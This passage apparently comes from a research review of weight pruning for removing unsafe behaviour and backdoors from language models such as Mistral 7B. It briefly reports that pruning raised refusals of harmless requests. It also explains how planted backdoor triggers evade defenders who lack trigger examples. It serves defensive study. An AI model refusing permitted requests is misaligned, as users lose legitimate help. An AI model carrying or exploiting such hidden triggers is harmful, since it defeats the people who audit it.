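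How the pruning was spread over the model made a large difference. Removing 3% of the weights from every part of Mistral 7B in a single pass lowered utility to 2.70 and still left 11.2% of answers unsafe. The better version removed weights only from the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers. It tried several sequences of removals, recomputed the scores after each step and kept the sequences that most raised the loss on unsafe answers relative to safe ones.

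These results don't show that the models contain a separate unsafe part. Mistral 7B went from refusing 55.7% of harmful requests to refusing 93.2%, so most of the improvement probably came from a stronger tendency to refuse, which would also explain the refusals of harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruned models could still write harmful answers when unable to refuse, but Si and colleagues didn't.

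### Hidden triggers

Backdoors are the strictest test of whether a score can find the weights behind a rare behaviour, because the researcher knows exactly what was planted and the backdoor has no visible effect on clean inputs.

A backdoor should be an easy case for the set difference if the defender has examples of the trigger. If the backdoor depends on a few weights that do nothing else, those weights get a high behaviour score on inputs with the trigger and a utility score of zero on clean inputs, so no selection rule has to trade one score off against the other. Without examples of the trigger, the defender can't compute the behaviour score, and the backdoor's weights look the same as unused ones.

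Fine-pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) needs only clean inputs, but it failed when a backdoor shared neurons with normal behaviour. A signed score on triggered examples might still help in that case, because it measures a weight's effect on the unwanted output as well as how active the weight is. But a defender with such examples would already know the trigger.

Scores computed from examples of one behaviour can sometimes find the weights behind another. Orgad and colleagues reduced one kind of harmful answer using examples of another, and reduced emergent misalignment on one subject using examples from a different one, apparently because the behaviours shared weights. There is less reason to expect this to work for a planted backdoor, because an attacker can choose a trigger and a response that have little in common with anything a defender would think to test.
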